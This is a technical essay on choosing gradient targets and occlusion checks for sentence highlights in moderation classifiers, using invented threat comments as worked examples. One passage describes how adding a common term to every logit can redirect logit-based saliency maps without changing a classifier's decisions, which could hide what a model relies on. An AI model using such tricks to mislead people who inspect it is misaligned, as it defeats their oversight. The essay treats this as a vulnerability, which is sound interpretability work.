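One test used 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus an equal number of decoys that copied the wording of the questions but described other functions. The researchers measured recall, the share of a fact's 50 documents that ranked in the top 50. They also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document.

| Loss used for the gradient | Recall with all tokens | Recall with the top ten tokens |
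|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

These results are for Grad-Dot on one dataset. Across all of Yu and colleagues' invented tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained the model. With a method called TRAK, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with log-odds, so log-odds had picked out documents that mattered more to the model. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results on this benchmark by at most six points in either direction.

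Cross-entropy loss changes the ranking because a language model predicts each token separately, so each token's gradient is multiplied by its own factor $1-p$. For example, a token with a log-odds gradient of 2.0 and a probability of 0.999 scores 0.002, while a token with a gradient of 0.5 and a probability of 0.60 scores 0.2. The token with the weaker gradient scores a hundred times as much.

A moderation classifier with one logit gives the whole text a single probability, and the log-odds of that probability are the logit itself, so the same switch couldn't reorder the text's sentences. The study also takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters instead of the embeddings, and ranks training documents instead of sentences. It is therefore not evidence that logits produce better sentence highlights within a comment.

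Something similar could happen in one moderation case. If a post is too long for the classifier, a developer may split it into passages and compute a probability for each. A tool that pooled the gradients of these probabilities would give the lowest scores to the sentences in the most obvious violation, and might highlight a borderline remark instead. Using gradients of the logits would avoid this.

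### Two threats and a late bus

Now take a comment that says: "I'm coming to break your legs. You won't walk again. The bus was late today." An invented classifier represents the two threats by the numbers $a$ and $b$ and the remark about the bus by $c$, and computes

$$z = -3 + 6\cdot\min(1,\,a+b) + 0.5c$$

The minimum caps the evidence of a threat, so one clear threat reaches the cap and a second adds nothing. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0.2$. The logit is then $-3 + 6 + 0.1 = 3.1$ and the probability is 0.96, so the classifier flags the comment at a threshold of 0.5.

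The sum $a + b$ is 2, far above the cap, so a small change to either threat doesn't change the logit, and both slopes are 0. The slope for the bus remark is still 0.5.

| | First threat | Second threat | Bus remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fall in the logit if only this sentence goes | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |

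Gradient × input and the gradient norm both highlight the bus remark. Rescaling the colours makes the mistake worse by showing that remark at full brightness. Removing one sentence at a time gives the same result, because either threat alone is enough to reach the cap. The threats' effect appears only when both are removed. The logit then falls by 6, to −2.9, the probability drops to 0.05 and the flag disappears.

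Switching from the probability to the logit can't help here because the table already uses the logit. Output saturation multiplies every sentence's score by the same factor, whereas internal saturation has eliminated the scores of the two threats without affecting the bus remark's score.

The cap may look contrived, but ordinary parts of a network can produce it. A ReLU is a common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The cap in the example is a ReLU in disguise:

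$$\min(1,\,a+b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

When both threats are present, the ReLU receives −1, so its output and slope are both 0. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image heat maps, names this zero-gradient region and the saturation of the sigmoid as reasons why gradients vanish.

Many transformers use smoother components, whose slope becomes small without reaching exactly 0, but the highlight can still be wrong. If $6(1-e^{-3(a+b)})$ replaces the capped term, gradient × input gives each threat about 0.045, still less than half the score of the bus remark. This arithmetic doesn't show how often trained moderation classifiers behave this way. If they do, the comments most at risk of a wrong highlight are those that repeat the same kind of abuse, which are often the worst ones.

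### What a correct estimate can miss

Shi and colleagues also give a bound on how far a gradient-based estimate can be from the effect of actually replacing a piece of the input. If $d$ is the change from the piece's embedding to its replacement, and $H$ is the largest curvature of the score along the way, the error is at most

$$\frac{H}{2}\,\|d\|^2$$

The estimate is therefore accurate when the score changes nearly linearly between the original and the replacement. The proof assumes a smooth function, and the researchers note that a ReLU can break this assumption if the replacement crosses the point where the ReLU's slope changes suddenly.

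In the two-threat comment, the estimate passes this test perfectly but is still misleading. Removing one threat lowers $a + b$ from 2 to 1, and the logit is flat over that range, so the gradient correctly predicts no change. A more accurate estimate of the same quantity would give the same zeros. The bound concerns replacing one piece while everything else stays in place, but the threats' effect appears only when both are removed.

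Measuring in the opposite direction, from a neutral baseline, works better here. Wang and colleagues define an input part's contribution as the amount it adds to the baseline score when everything else is absent. In the example, either threat alone raises the logit from −3 to 3, so each contributes 6, while the bus remark contributes 0.1. Their heat maps apply the same idea to whole regions of an image. In one photograph, the head had the highest gradient-based weight but raised the score less than the other regions did when each was shown alone.

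Adding one sentence at a time to an empty text finds duplicated evidence but misses evidence that only works in combination. In the earlier example of "I know where he sleeps" and "I have the petrol", neither sentence is a threat without the other, so each would add 0. Removing one sentence at a time finds such combinations but misses duplicated evidence.

Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the logit between the baseline and the actual comment can reveal a problem. In the two-threat comment, the gradient × input scores add up to 0.1, but setting all three numbers to zero lowers the logit by 6.1. A gap this large shows that the slopes at the actual comment explain little of that change. The check requires only one extra run of the classifier, on the baseline, but it can't identify which sentences have lost their scores.

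### Mixed targets and curvature

To combine the advantages of logits and probabilities, Cai proposes a target called the residual softmax target, which adds the two scales together:

$$U = z + \log p$$

In a classifier with one logit, the gradient of the mixed target, the logit plus the log-probability, is $(2-p)\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the logit gradient for sentence $i$. A logit gradient of 2.0 becomes 2.8 at a probability of 0.60 and 2.002 at 0.999, so the mixed target's gradient does not shrink toward zero as the classifier becomes certain. But every sentence's gradient is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking is the same as with the plain logit. The log-probability term can change the ranking only when there are several labels, because it then also depends on the other labels' logits.

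Cai tested heat-map methods on twelve image networks and gave every method the mixed target in the main comparison, so the results compare the methods with each other but can't isolate the benefit of the target. The mixed target would not help in the two-threat example, because the factor $2-p$ multiplies a slope of 0. The bus remark would still rank first.

The same paper contains a more ambitious idea. It corrects gradient × input using second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. If $e$ is the input, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected score for each part is its entry in $e$ multiplied by the matching entry in

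$$g - \tfrac{1}{2}He$$

The correction takes only one more backward pass than the ordinary gradient. In the petrol example, where the two sentences' gradient × input scores added up to twice the true total, it lowers each score from 1 to ½, the same result as integrated gradients.

The correction fails for the two threats. On a flat stretch, the slopes and their changes are both 0, so the correction is 0 too. A method that only takes derivatives at the actual comment can't detect a drop that begins some distance away, however many it takes.

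### Integrated gradients on a flat path

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual comment. In the two-threat example, the path starts with all three numbers at zero and raises them together. Halfway along, $a + b$ reaches its cap of 1. Each threat has a slope of 6 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to 3. The bus remark has a slope of 0.5 throughout, and multiplying by its value of 0.2 gives 0.1. The three scores add up to 6.1, which equals the rise in the logit from −3 to 3.1.

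The flat half of this path adds nothing to the threats' scores because their slopes there are exactly 0. In image networks, the flat part does add to the scores, as Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They computed integrated gradients for 2,500 photographs in three networks, using the logit as the target and an all-zero image as the baseline. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise, and calculated the pixel scores for the steep part and the flat part separately.

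By completeness, the scores from the flat part can add up to only 10% of the rise. But individual pixels had large positive and negative scores that mostly cancelled out. To compare the two parts, the researchers treated each set of pixel scores as a vector and measured its length.

| Network | Point on the path where the logit reaches 90% of its rise | Length of the flat part's scores relative to the steep part's |
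|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

In all three networks, most of the final map's magnitude came from the flat stretch where the logit barely changed, partly because that stretch was so long. Even when the flat stretch was defined as starting after 99% of the logit's rise, its scores still had a larger total magnitude than the steep stretch's in Inception-v3 and a slightly larger one in ResNet-50.

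This could reverse the ranking of two sentences. Suppose the steep part of the path gives sentence X a score of 1 and sentence Y a score of 2. On the flat part, X has a positive slope and Y an equally strong negative one, so the logit stays level while X gains 2 points and Y loses 2. The final scores are 3 for X and 0 for Y, which puts X ahead. They still add up to 3, so they pass the completeness check.

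Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the scores from the steep part. To test it, they blanked out pixels in steps of 10%, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means the ranking separated important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly. With Split IG, the area rose from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, from 0.146 to 0.171 for ResNet-50 and from 0.128 to 0.142 for VGG-19. The scores also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the images.

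These improvements of 10 to 17% were on convolutional networks for images. The results may differ for text classifiers because their embeddings, baselines and architecture are different, and the researchers call for more work on the last two. Adding up signed token scores might also cancel some of the noise if the positive and negative scores fall within the same sentence, while adding up absolute scores would count all of it.

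Split IG's shortened path can also stop before the comment reaches the threshold for a flag. Suppose the threshold in the two-threat example is 0.95. The path stops when the logit has completed 90% of its rise, at 2.49, where the probability is 0.92. The scores would then explain how the comment came close to a flag, but not what took it over the threshold. Someone using Split IG for moderation should check that the shortened path crosses the threshold, and extend it if it doesn't.

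Using the probability as the target would also reduce the influence of a flat stretch near 1, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small there. Miglani and colleagues note that this can sometimes help but isn't a general cure. Unlike with a single gradient, it also weights sentences differently depending on where along the path they affect the output, because the factor is the same for all sentences at each point but changes along the path.

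Suppose sentence A raises the logit from −3 to 3 on the first half of a path, and sentence B raises it from 3 to 10 on the second half. With the logit as the target, A scores 6 and B scores 7. With the probability as the target, A scores about 0.91, for the rise from 0.05 to 0.95, and B scores only the remaining 0.05. B drops from first to a distant second because its contribution came when the probability was already high. This order comes from the artificial path between the baseline and the comment, not from the order in which the user wrote the sentences.

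For this reason, the logit is also the safer target for integrated gradients. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the network's output and the size of its gradients along the path before trusting the scores. This adds almost no computation, because integrated gradients already uses every point the plot needs. If the logit levels off early while the gradients stay large, they suggest comparing the ordinary scores with those from Split IG. For a sentence highlighter, the main check is whether both versions rank the same sentence first.

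## Which label should the gradient be taken for?

When a classifier has only one logit, taking the gradient of that logit works well. Many moderation classifiers have one logit for each label, and each logit gives its own saliency map of the same comment. Someone building a highlighter has to choose one logit or combine them, and that choice can change which sentence ranks highest. The best target depends on how the classifier turns its logits into a flag and on what the reader wants to know.

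### Four label designs

| Design | Rule for flagging | Target that matches the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | The probability passes a threshold | The logit |
| Two logits, "flag" and "safe", with a softmax | The probability of "flag" passes a threshold | The "flag" logit minus the "safe" logit |
| Several exclusive categories, one of them "safe", with a softmax | The total probability of the forbidden categories passes a threshold | The log-odds of that total |
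| Several independent labels, each with a sigmoid | Any label passes its own threshold | The logit of each label that passed |

If a classifier outputs a single logit $z$ for "flag", the probability of "safe" is $1-\sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, so the logit for "safe" is $-z$. Switching the target from one label to the other therefore reverses every gradient without changing its length. The gradient norm gives the same map for both labels, and gradient × input gives the same numbers with opposite signs.

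With two logits and a softmax, the probability of a flag is

$$p_{\text{flag}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{flag}}}}{e^{z_{\text{flag}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{flag}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, but each logit has its own gradient and can give its own saliency map. If a sentence of legal jargon adds 2 to both logits, either map would highlight it strongly, even though deleting it would not change the probability.

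Independent labels don't compete in this way. Suppose an operator flags violence above 0.5 and hate above 0.9, and a comment scores 0.6 for violence and 0.85 for hate. Only the violence score passes its threshold, so the violence logit is the right target even though hate has the higher probability. If both scores had passed, the reader would need a saliency map for each label, because a threat in one sentence might account for the violence flag and a slur in another for the hate flag. Deleting either sentence would then leave the other flag in place.

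A tool that automatically explains the most probable label can also explain the wrong one with a softmax. To avoid missing threats, an operator might flag every comment whose probability of violence exceeds 0.3. A comment at 0.35 for violence and 0.6 for "safe" would get a flag, but the tool would explain the "safe" label.

### The softmax gradient is already a comparison

With several exclusive labels, the gradient of one label's probability involves every logit. Let $t$ be the target label and let $k$ run over all the labels, including $t$. The logarithm of the softmax probability is

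$$\log p_t = z_t - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the last term is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the labels' probabilities:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, $\nabla z_t$ equals $\sum_k p_k \nabla z_t$, and the two terms fit under one sum. Multiplying by $p_t$ turns the gradient of the log-probability into the gradient of the probability:

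$$\nabla p_t = p_t\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_k)$$

The term for $k=t$ is zero. Each remaining term compares the target with one rival label, weighted by the rival's probability. If violence has a probability of 0.70, harassment 0.25 and "safe" 0.05, the comparison with harassment has five times the weight of the comparison with "safe". With only two labels, there is a single comparison, multiplied by the shrinking factor $p(1-p)$.

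*ECSEL* (2026) derives the same result for proportional changes in the input of an equation-based classifier. It interprets the result to mean that a feature raises a label's probability only when it raises that label's logit by more than the weighted average change across all labels. A sentence that adds 3 points to the violence logit can therefore lower the probability of violence if it adds more to the logit of a strong rival label.

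Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue for this kind of comparison in image recognition. A feature that matters for one class may matter for others too, so an explanation of a single class can miss what distinguishes that class from the rest. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in a review of the method's reproducibility, describe it as starting the backward pass after the softmax instead of before it.

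### Two sentences, three rankings

Take a comment with two sentences. Sentence A is "You pathetic coward, I'm going to hurt you" and sentence B is "The petrol is already in my car." An invented classifier has three exclusive labels, and the sentences have these signed scores, such as sums of gradient × input:

| Target | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Harassment logit | 1.9 | −0.5 | A |
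| Safe logit | 0.1 | −1.0 | A |
| Violence minus safe | 1.9 | 2.0 | B, narrowly |
| Violence minus harassment | 0.1 | 1.5 | B |

The violence logit is the target for finding which sentence added most to the raw violence score. That sentence is A, but when labels compete, the violence score alone doesn't determine which label the classifier chooses.

The violence logit minus the "safe" logit is the target to use when explaining why the classifier scores violence above "safe". B ranks slightly higher on this target because it raises the violence logit by a point and lowers the "safe" logit by a point. A moderator who saw only the violence map would miss the drop in the "safe" logit, which is half of B's effect.

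"Violence minus harassment" is the target for asking why the classifier labeled the comment as violence rather than harassment. B accounts for that choice, while A explains almost none of it because it raises both logits by nearly the same amount. The choice could matter to a user whom the platform suspended for violence, if harassment would have brought only a warning.

The gradient of the violence probability also ranks B first. With probabilities of 0.70 for violence, 0.25 for harassment and 0.05 for "safe", the formula gives about 0.08 for A and about 0.33 for B. B would rank first at any other probabilities too, because it leads in both comparisons and the formula only combines them. Unlike in a classifier with one logit, the gradients of the logit and the probability rank the sentences differently here, and saturation doesn't cause the difference.

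None of these targets quite matches the question most people would ask, which is why the platform flagged the comment at all. If the operator flags any comment whose forbidden categories together pass a threshold, the matching target is the log-odds of everything except "safe":

$$\log\frac{1-p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}}} = \log\!\!\sum_{k\neq \text{safe}}\! e^{z_k} \;-\; z_{\text{safe}}$$

Its gradient is a weighted average of the violence and harassment gradients, minus the "safe" gradient. The weights are the two labels' shares of the forbidden total, 0.74 and 0.26. A scores 1.87 and B scores 1.61, so A comes first again. A supports both forbidden labels, and either label leads to a flag.

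Subtracting one row of the table from another works because gradient × input is linear in the target, so the score for a difference of two targets equals the difference of their scores. Integrated gradients has the same property if the baseline and path stay fixed, and so does a signed sum or mean over a sentence's tokens. Gradient norms lack this property. If a token's gradients for two labels are (3, 4) and (4, 3), both norms are 5 and their difference is 0, but the difference between the gradients is (−1, 1), whose norm is about 1.41. Comparing two labels with norms therefore requires subtracting the logits before taking the gradient.

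### Adding the same amount to every logit

A softmax has a property that makes any single logit hard to trust. Add the same number $c$ to every logit, and every exponential in the formula grows by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_t}}{e^c\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_t$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, even if that amount depends on the text. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two networks can therefore have the same probabilities and probability gradients but very different logit gradients.

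Suppose the comment also contains a sentence C, "Lovely weather today", which scores 0 for all three labels. A developer adds the same term to every logit, raising C's score to 5 for each label. The new classifier gives every comment the same probabilities as the old one, so it makes the same decisions, but its violence map now highlights C. The differences between logits haven't changed, because subtracting one logit from another cancels the added term.

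This can happen with only two labels. Let $d$ be the "flag" logit minus the "safe" logit. One network could produce "flag" and "safe" logits of $d$ and 0, and another could produce 0 and $-d$. Both networks classify every comment the same way, but the second network's "flag" logit never changes, so the map of its gradient is blank.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas made such a change to VGG19, a network trained to recognise objects in images. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heat maps drawn from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Heat maps drawn from the probabilities stayed the same. Further training wouldn't repair the altered network, because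 the extra term has no effect on the loss.

A person with access to a model repository could use this to discredit a classifier, or perhaps to hide what it relies on, and nobody would notice from its decisions. Lerma and Lucas also think training could conceivably produce such a term by accident. But they altered their network by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how large the common term is in an ordinary network.

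Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the same mathematical point and call individual logit gradients "meaningless on their own". Yet logit maps of ordinary image networks usually do highlight the object. They suggest this is because a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. The map would then show what makes the picture a typical dog, which needn't be what separates dogs from cats.

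To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave one version an extra training objective that made its logits a better measure of typicality, and another an objective that made them a worse one. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and recorded how well the network still classified the images. Gradients from the first version were better at finding pixels the ordinary network didn't need than that network's own gradients, and gradients from the second version were the worst. This supports the idea that logit gradients carry information other than what decides between classes. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients if possible.

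For moderation, the warning applies only to classifiers with a softmax. With a single logit or independent labels, adding 5 points to a logit changes its probability, so the probability fixes the logit and there is no room for a hidden term. The advice to use the plain logit still holds for these designs. With a softmax, the difference between two logits is safer, because

$$z_t - z_r = \log p_t - \log p_r$$

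where $r$ is the rival label. The right-hand side contains only probabilities, so two classifiers with identical probabilities for every input must have the same map. The gradient of the difference also doesn't vanish when the classifier is nearly certain. Cai's mixed target shares that advantage but still contains a plain logit, so a hidden term can redraw its map.

Researchers also disagree about which score to use with integrated gradients. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities because plain logits can give different scores for two networks that behave identically. But using probabilities gives too little weight to evidence that appears late on the path from the baseline to the input. The logit difference avoids both problems.

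Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss can change its gradient enormously while hardly changing its value. The same change would work on a logit difference. Two classifiers with almost identical probabilities can therefore still have different saliency maps, and only exact equality rules this out.

### Do contrasts make better explanations?

Another argument for a contrastive target comes from how people explain things. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) draws on social science research showing that people usually explain why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another (the foil). If someone asks why a company hired a candidate, people don't answer that she applied for the job, because the implied foil is that she applied and the company turned her down. A reader who sees a highlight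 with no stated foil will supply one, possibly the wrong one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* goes further, arguing that highlights must be contrastive to mean anything to people.

Jacovi and colleagues tested the idea on short biographies, using a RoBERTa model that assigned each person one of 27 professions. They masked names and pronouns and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for its chosen profession over one other profession. For people the model classed as paralegals, the preference over "attorney" fell by about 10.5 percentage points. The preference over "composer" fell by 0.02. About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, compared with 38% of the attorneys, and the model seems to have used gender to tell the two similar jobs apart. A developer who compared paralegals only with composers would have seen almost no effect from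 the masking.

This experiment masked words instead of taking gradients, but its finding about foils should apply to gradients too. For example, a moderation classifier might use the name of an ethnic group mainly to separate hate from harassment. The gradient of the hate score minus the harassment score could reveal that, while the gradient of the hate score minus the safe score might mostly highlight an insult that is evidence for both hate and harassment.

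In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) took the gradient of one word's output minus another's in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two language models that predict the next word. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". The plain gradient × input map usually favours the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little more than why the prediction ends in "-ing". When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the map highlighted "dog". With "walking" in place of "crying", it highlighted "stop".

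A second test used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word, and therefore which earlier word should matter. Contrastive maps ranked that earlier word higher overall, and plain maps didn't always beat random scores. In a third test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain from the contrast is small, and the task favours it, since the students had to choose between two words.

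Yin and Neubig say that plain maps are less informative for a language model, which chooses from tens of thousands of words, than in text classification, where there are few labels. Their results may therefore matter more for guard models that write their verdict as a word than for a classifier with three labels.

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found much less difference in text classification. It compared plain and contrastive explanations on four datasets, including film reviews and the same kind of biographies, with three models in three sizes each. The methods included the gradient norm and gradient × input. The two kinds of explanation agreed closely, and neither matched the words people had marked better than the other. People who marked 100 biographies also chose largely the same words whether or not the researchers named an alternative profession,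 which counts against the claim that people naturally explain by contrast.

At least with two labels, the agreement may come partly from training. The cross-entropy loss pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so they may end up close to negatives of each other. Subtracting one from the other then roughly doubles every score without changing the ranking.

The study suggests that most highlights would stay the same, although none of its datasets was about moderation, and close agreement on average doesn't rule out differences on individual comments like the one about the petrol. The strongest reason to use a logit difference with a softmax is therefore mathematical, since the difference follows the probabilities that decide the flag. Its gradient takes one backward pass, the same as a plain logit's.

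### Choosing the rival

A contrast requires a rival label, and the table for sentences A and B shows how much the choice of rival can matter. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), an early paper on images, puts the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" but leaves open which Q a reader has in mind. Jacovi and colleagues consider one rival label at a time and leave combinations to future work.

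*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that chooses the new label automatically. The method edits a text until the classifier changes its label, and the edit shows what the original label depended on. In one example, adding the word "jobs" to a headline about technology changes its label from science to business. Two earlier methods required the user to name the new label, but this one searches all the alternatives and picks the one that gives the best edit.

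Choosing the rival label automatically is convenient for sorting news, but in moderation the nearest label may be another violation. The smallest edit to a violent threat might turn it into harassment, which the platform would still remove. Someone who wants to know how to get the post back needs "safe" as the rival label.

Picking the most probable rival has a further drawback. Suppose harassment has a probability of 0.16 and "safe" has 0.14. A trivial edit could reverse their order, and the highlight might jump from one sentence to another although the classifier's behaviour had hardly changed. Using the log-odds of the target label removes the sudden switch:

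$$\nabla\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \sum_{k\neq t}\frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_k)$$

This is the softmax comparison with the rival labels' weights rescaled to add up to 1, so the result doesn't shrink as $p_t$ approaches 1. With the earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, sentence A scores 0.40 and sentence B scores 1.58. The rival label with the highest probability still counts most, and its influence changes gradually.

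The weights also make the result harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell how much of it concerns harassment and how much concerns "safe". A user who wants to appeal would find one clearly labelled contrast easier to understand, and the tool should print it next to the highlight, as "violence, compared with safe".

### Explaining mistakes

When a classifier makes a mistake, a developer can take the gradient for either the predicted label or the correct one. Jacovi and colleagues treat the wrong prediction as the fact and the correct label as the foil. If the classifier wrongly labels a safe text as "violence", the developer would then take the gradient of "violence minus safe", and the sentence that did most to favour "violence" over "safe" would get the highest score.

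Suppose a comment reads "That quiz killed me. I'm going to murder my brother for suggesting it. We laughed all evening." The classifier labels it violent, and a reviewer decides it is harmless. The gradient of the "safe" logit alone might highlight the sentence about laughing, which is the best evidence for the correct label but doesn't explain the error. The gradient of the difference between the "violent" and "safe" logits would probably highlight the joke about murder.

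The label that reviewers consider correct can also be wrong. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a model classified whether one sentence follows from another. In the first sentence, men were trying to score a goal. In the second, some men in jerseys were watching football in a bar. The model predicted that the second might or might not be true, which was an error according to the dataset's label. The researchers thought "bar" was a sensible reason to predict this rather than "it follows", and they suggest that contrasts might help find labelling mistakes. A developer investigating a false positive should likewise consider that the classifier may have been right.

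Suppose a classifier predicts "safe" for the message "Meet me behind the school. Bring the money or your sister gets hurt. Just kidding, lol." when the correct label is "violence". The three sentences score 0.1, 1.2 and −2.5 for "violence minus safe", and the same scores with opposite signs explain "safe minus violence". A tool that highlights only positive scores would mark the threat in the first case and the "just kidding" in the second. Together, these results show that the classifier responded to the threat but the joke outweighed it. The developer probably needs more training examples in which people disguise threats as jokes.

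The missed threat might instead score close to zero. That could mean the classifier doesn't recognise it, perhaps because the writer used coded language. Internal saturation could also cause a near-zero score.

Researchers sometimes use the correct label, whatever the model predicted. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, took the gradient of the correct label's logit and compared the result with words that people had marked as supporting the correct answer. The choice of label hardly matters for their film-review classifier, which was right 91.2% of the time. Their model for commonsense questions was right only 48.5% of the time, so for about half the questions the correct label's map explains an answer that the model didn't give. Chiang and Lee suggest that the model's low accuracy may have kept the methods from explaining its decisions well.

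A moderation study with the same design could make its highlights look like better explanations than they are. If the classifier missed a violent threat, the gradient of the correct label's logit, violence, might still highlight exactly the sentence that reviewers had marked. The match would show that the violence logit responds to the threat, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier let the comment through.

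Nobody knows the correct label when a live tool flags a text, so the label for the gradient has to be chosen from the platform's policy. If the policy is to remove anything violent or harassing, moderators need the gradient of the combined log-odds of all the forbidden labels. If the penalty depends on the category, they also need the gradient of the contrast between the category applied and the next most serious one. Developers can use the correct label to study what went wrong only after a reviewer has decided the case.

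## Does removing the highlighted sentences change the decision?

The most direct way to check whether a highlighted sentence affected the classifier's decision is to delete it and run the classifier again. Occlusion means removing or masking part of a text and measuring how the score changes. A developer can use occlusion to score sentences without gradients, or to test highlights from a gradient method.

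### Deleting the sentence, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that many later studies use. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, including film reviews and fact-checking claims, in which people marked the passages that support each label. The two measures ignore those marks and use only the model's output. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted part, then

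$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the classifier's score drops when the highlighted text is removed, and a large drop counts in the highlight's favour. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only the highlighted text is kept. Confusingly, a low sufficiency value is better, because it means the highlighted text is nearly enough on its own to produce the original score.

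Take the comment "I know where you park. Touch my sister again and I'll break your jaw. You'll be eating through a straw by Friday." A tool highlights the second sentence. The classifier gives the full comment a score of 0.95, the comment without that sentence 0.91, and the sentence alone 0.93. Comprehensiveness is 0.04 and sufficiency is 0.02. As with the landlord comment, whether the sentence is enough or needed depends on the threshold:

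| Threshold | Full comment (0.95) | Without the sentence (0.91) | Sentence alone (0.93) | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Enough, but not needed |
| 0.92 | Flag | No flag | Flag | Enough and needed |
| 0.94 | Flag | No flag | No flag | Needed, but not enough |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the highlighted sentence is enough to get the comment flagged, but the comment would be flagged without it too. The sentence scores 0.93 by itself, and removing it lowers the comment's score by only 0.04 because the other two sentences also supply enough evidence. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the tool highlighted the wrong sentence. The 0.93 also needs to be compared with the classifier's score for an empty comment, since it would mean little if that score were 0.90.

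Both measures use probabilities, so output saturation affects them as well. Deleting the sentence lowers the logit by about 0.63. The same drop would take a borderline comment from 0.60 to 0.44, removing its flag and giving a comprehensiveness of 0.16 instead of 0.04. For moderation, reporting the change in the logit and whether the comment is still flagged is more informative.

When a method scores every token, DeYoung and colleagues also delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the losses. The sentence-level equivalent is to delete the top sentence, then the top two, and so on. In the comment about the sister, this would show how many of the threats must be deleted before the score drops sharply.

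### Gradients are cheaper, but not always by much

A gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many sentences the text contains. Occlusion takes one forward pass for the full text and another for each deletion. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured the computation for a BERT classifier in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. For tweets, which averaged 20 words, deleting one word at a time took about 12 times as much computation as a gradient map. For film reviews, which averaged 835 words, it took about 120 times as much.

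Deleting sentences one at a time takes far less computation than deleting words. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Wikipedia passages that average 137.7 words but only 5.1 sentences, so each passage needs about five deletions instead of 138.

Occlusion needs four forward passes for the three-sentence landlord comment. A backward pass takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes, so the gradient map takes the equivalent of two or three. Integrated gradients with 100 steps would take much more compute than either. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to prefer gradients on short comments.

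Gradients save more computation on long posts. For a post with 60 sentences, deleting each sentence in turn takes 61 forward passes, including one for the full post, and deleting every possible pair takes another 1,770. A developer could instead use gradients to pick five candidates, then delete each one and each of their ten pairs, which takes only 15 deletions. However, internal saturation may give the sentences the classifier relied on small gradients, so the shortlist could miss them.

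### What if the shortened text is unlike anything in training?

A deletion test relies on the classifier working normally on the shortened text. Rychener and colleagues imagine a sentiment classifier that is perfect on natural text but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice." flips its prediction. Under a deletion test, "was" would therefore appear to express the praise, but the flip only shows how the classifier behaves on ungrammatical text.

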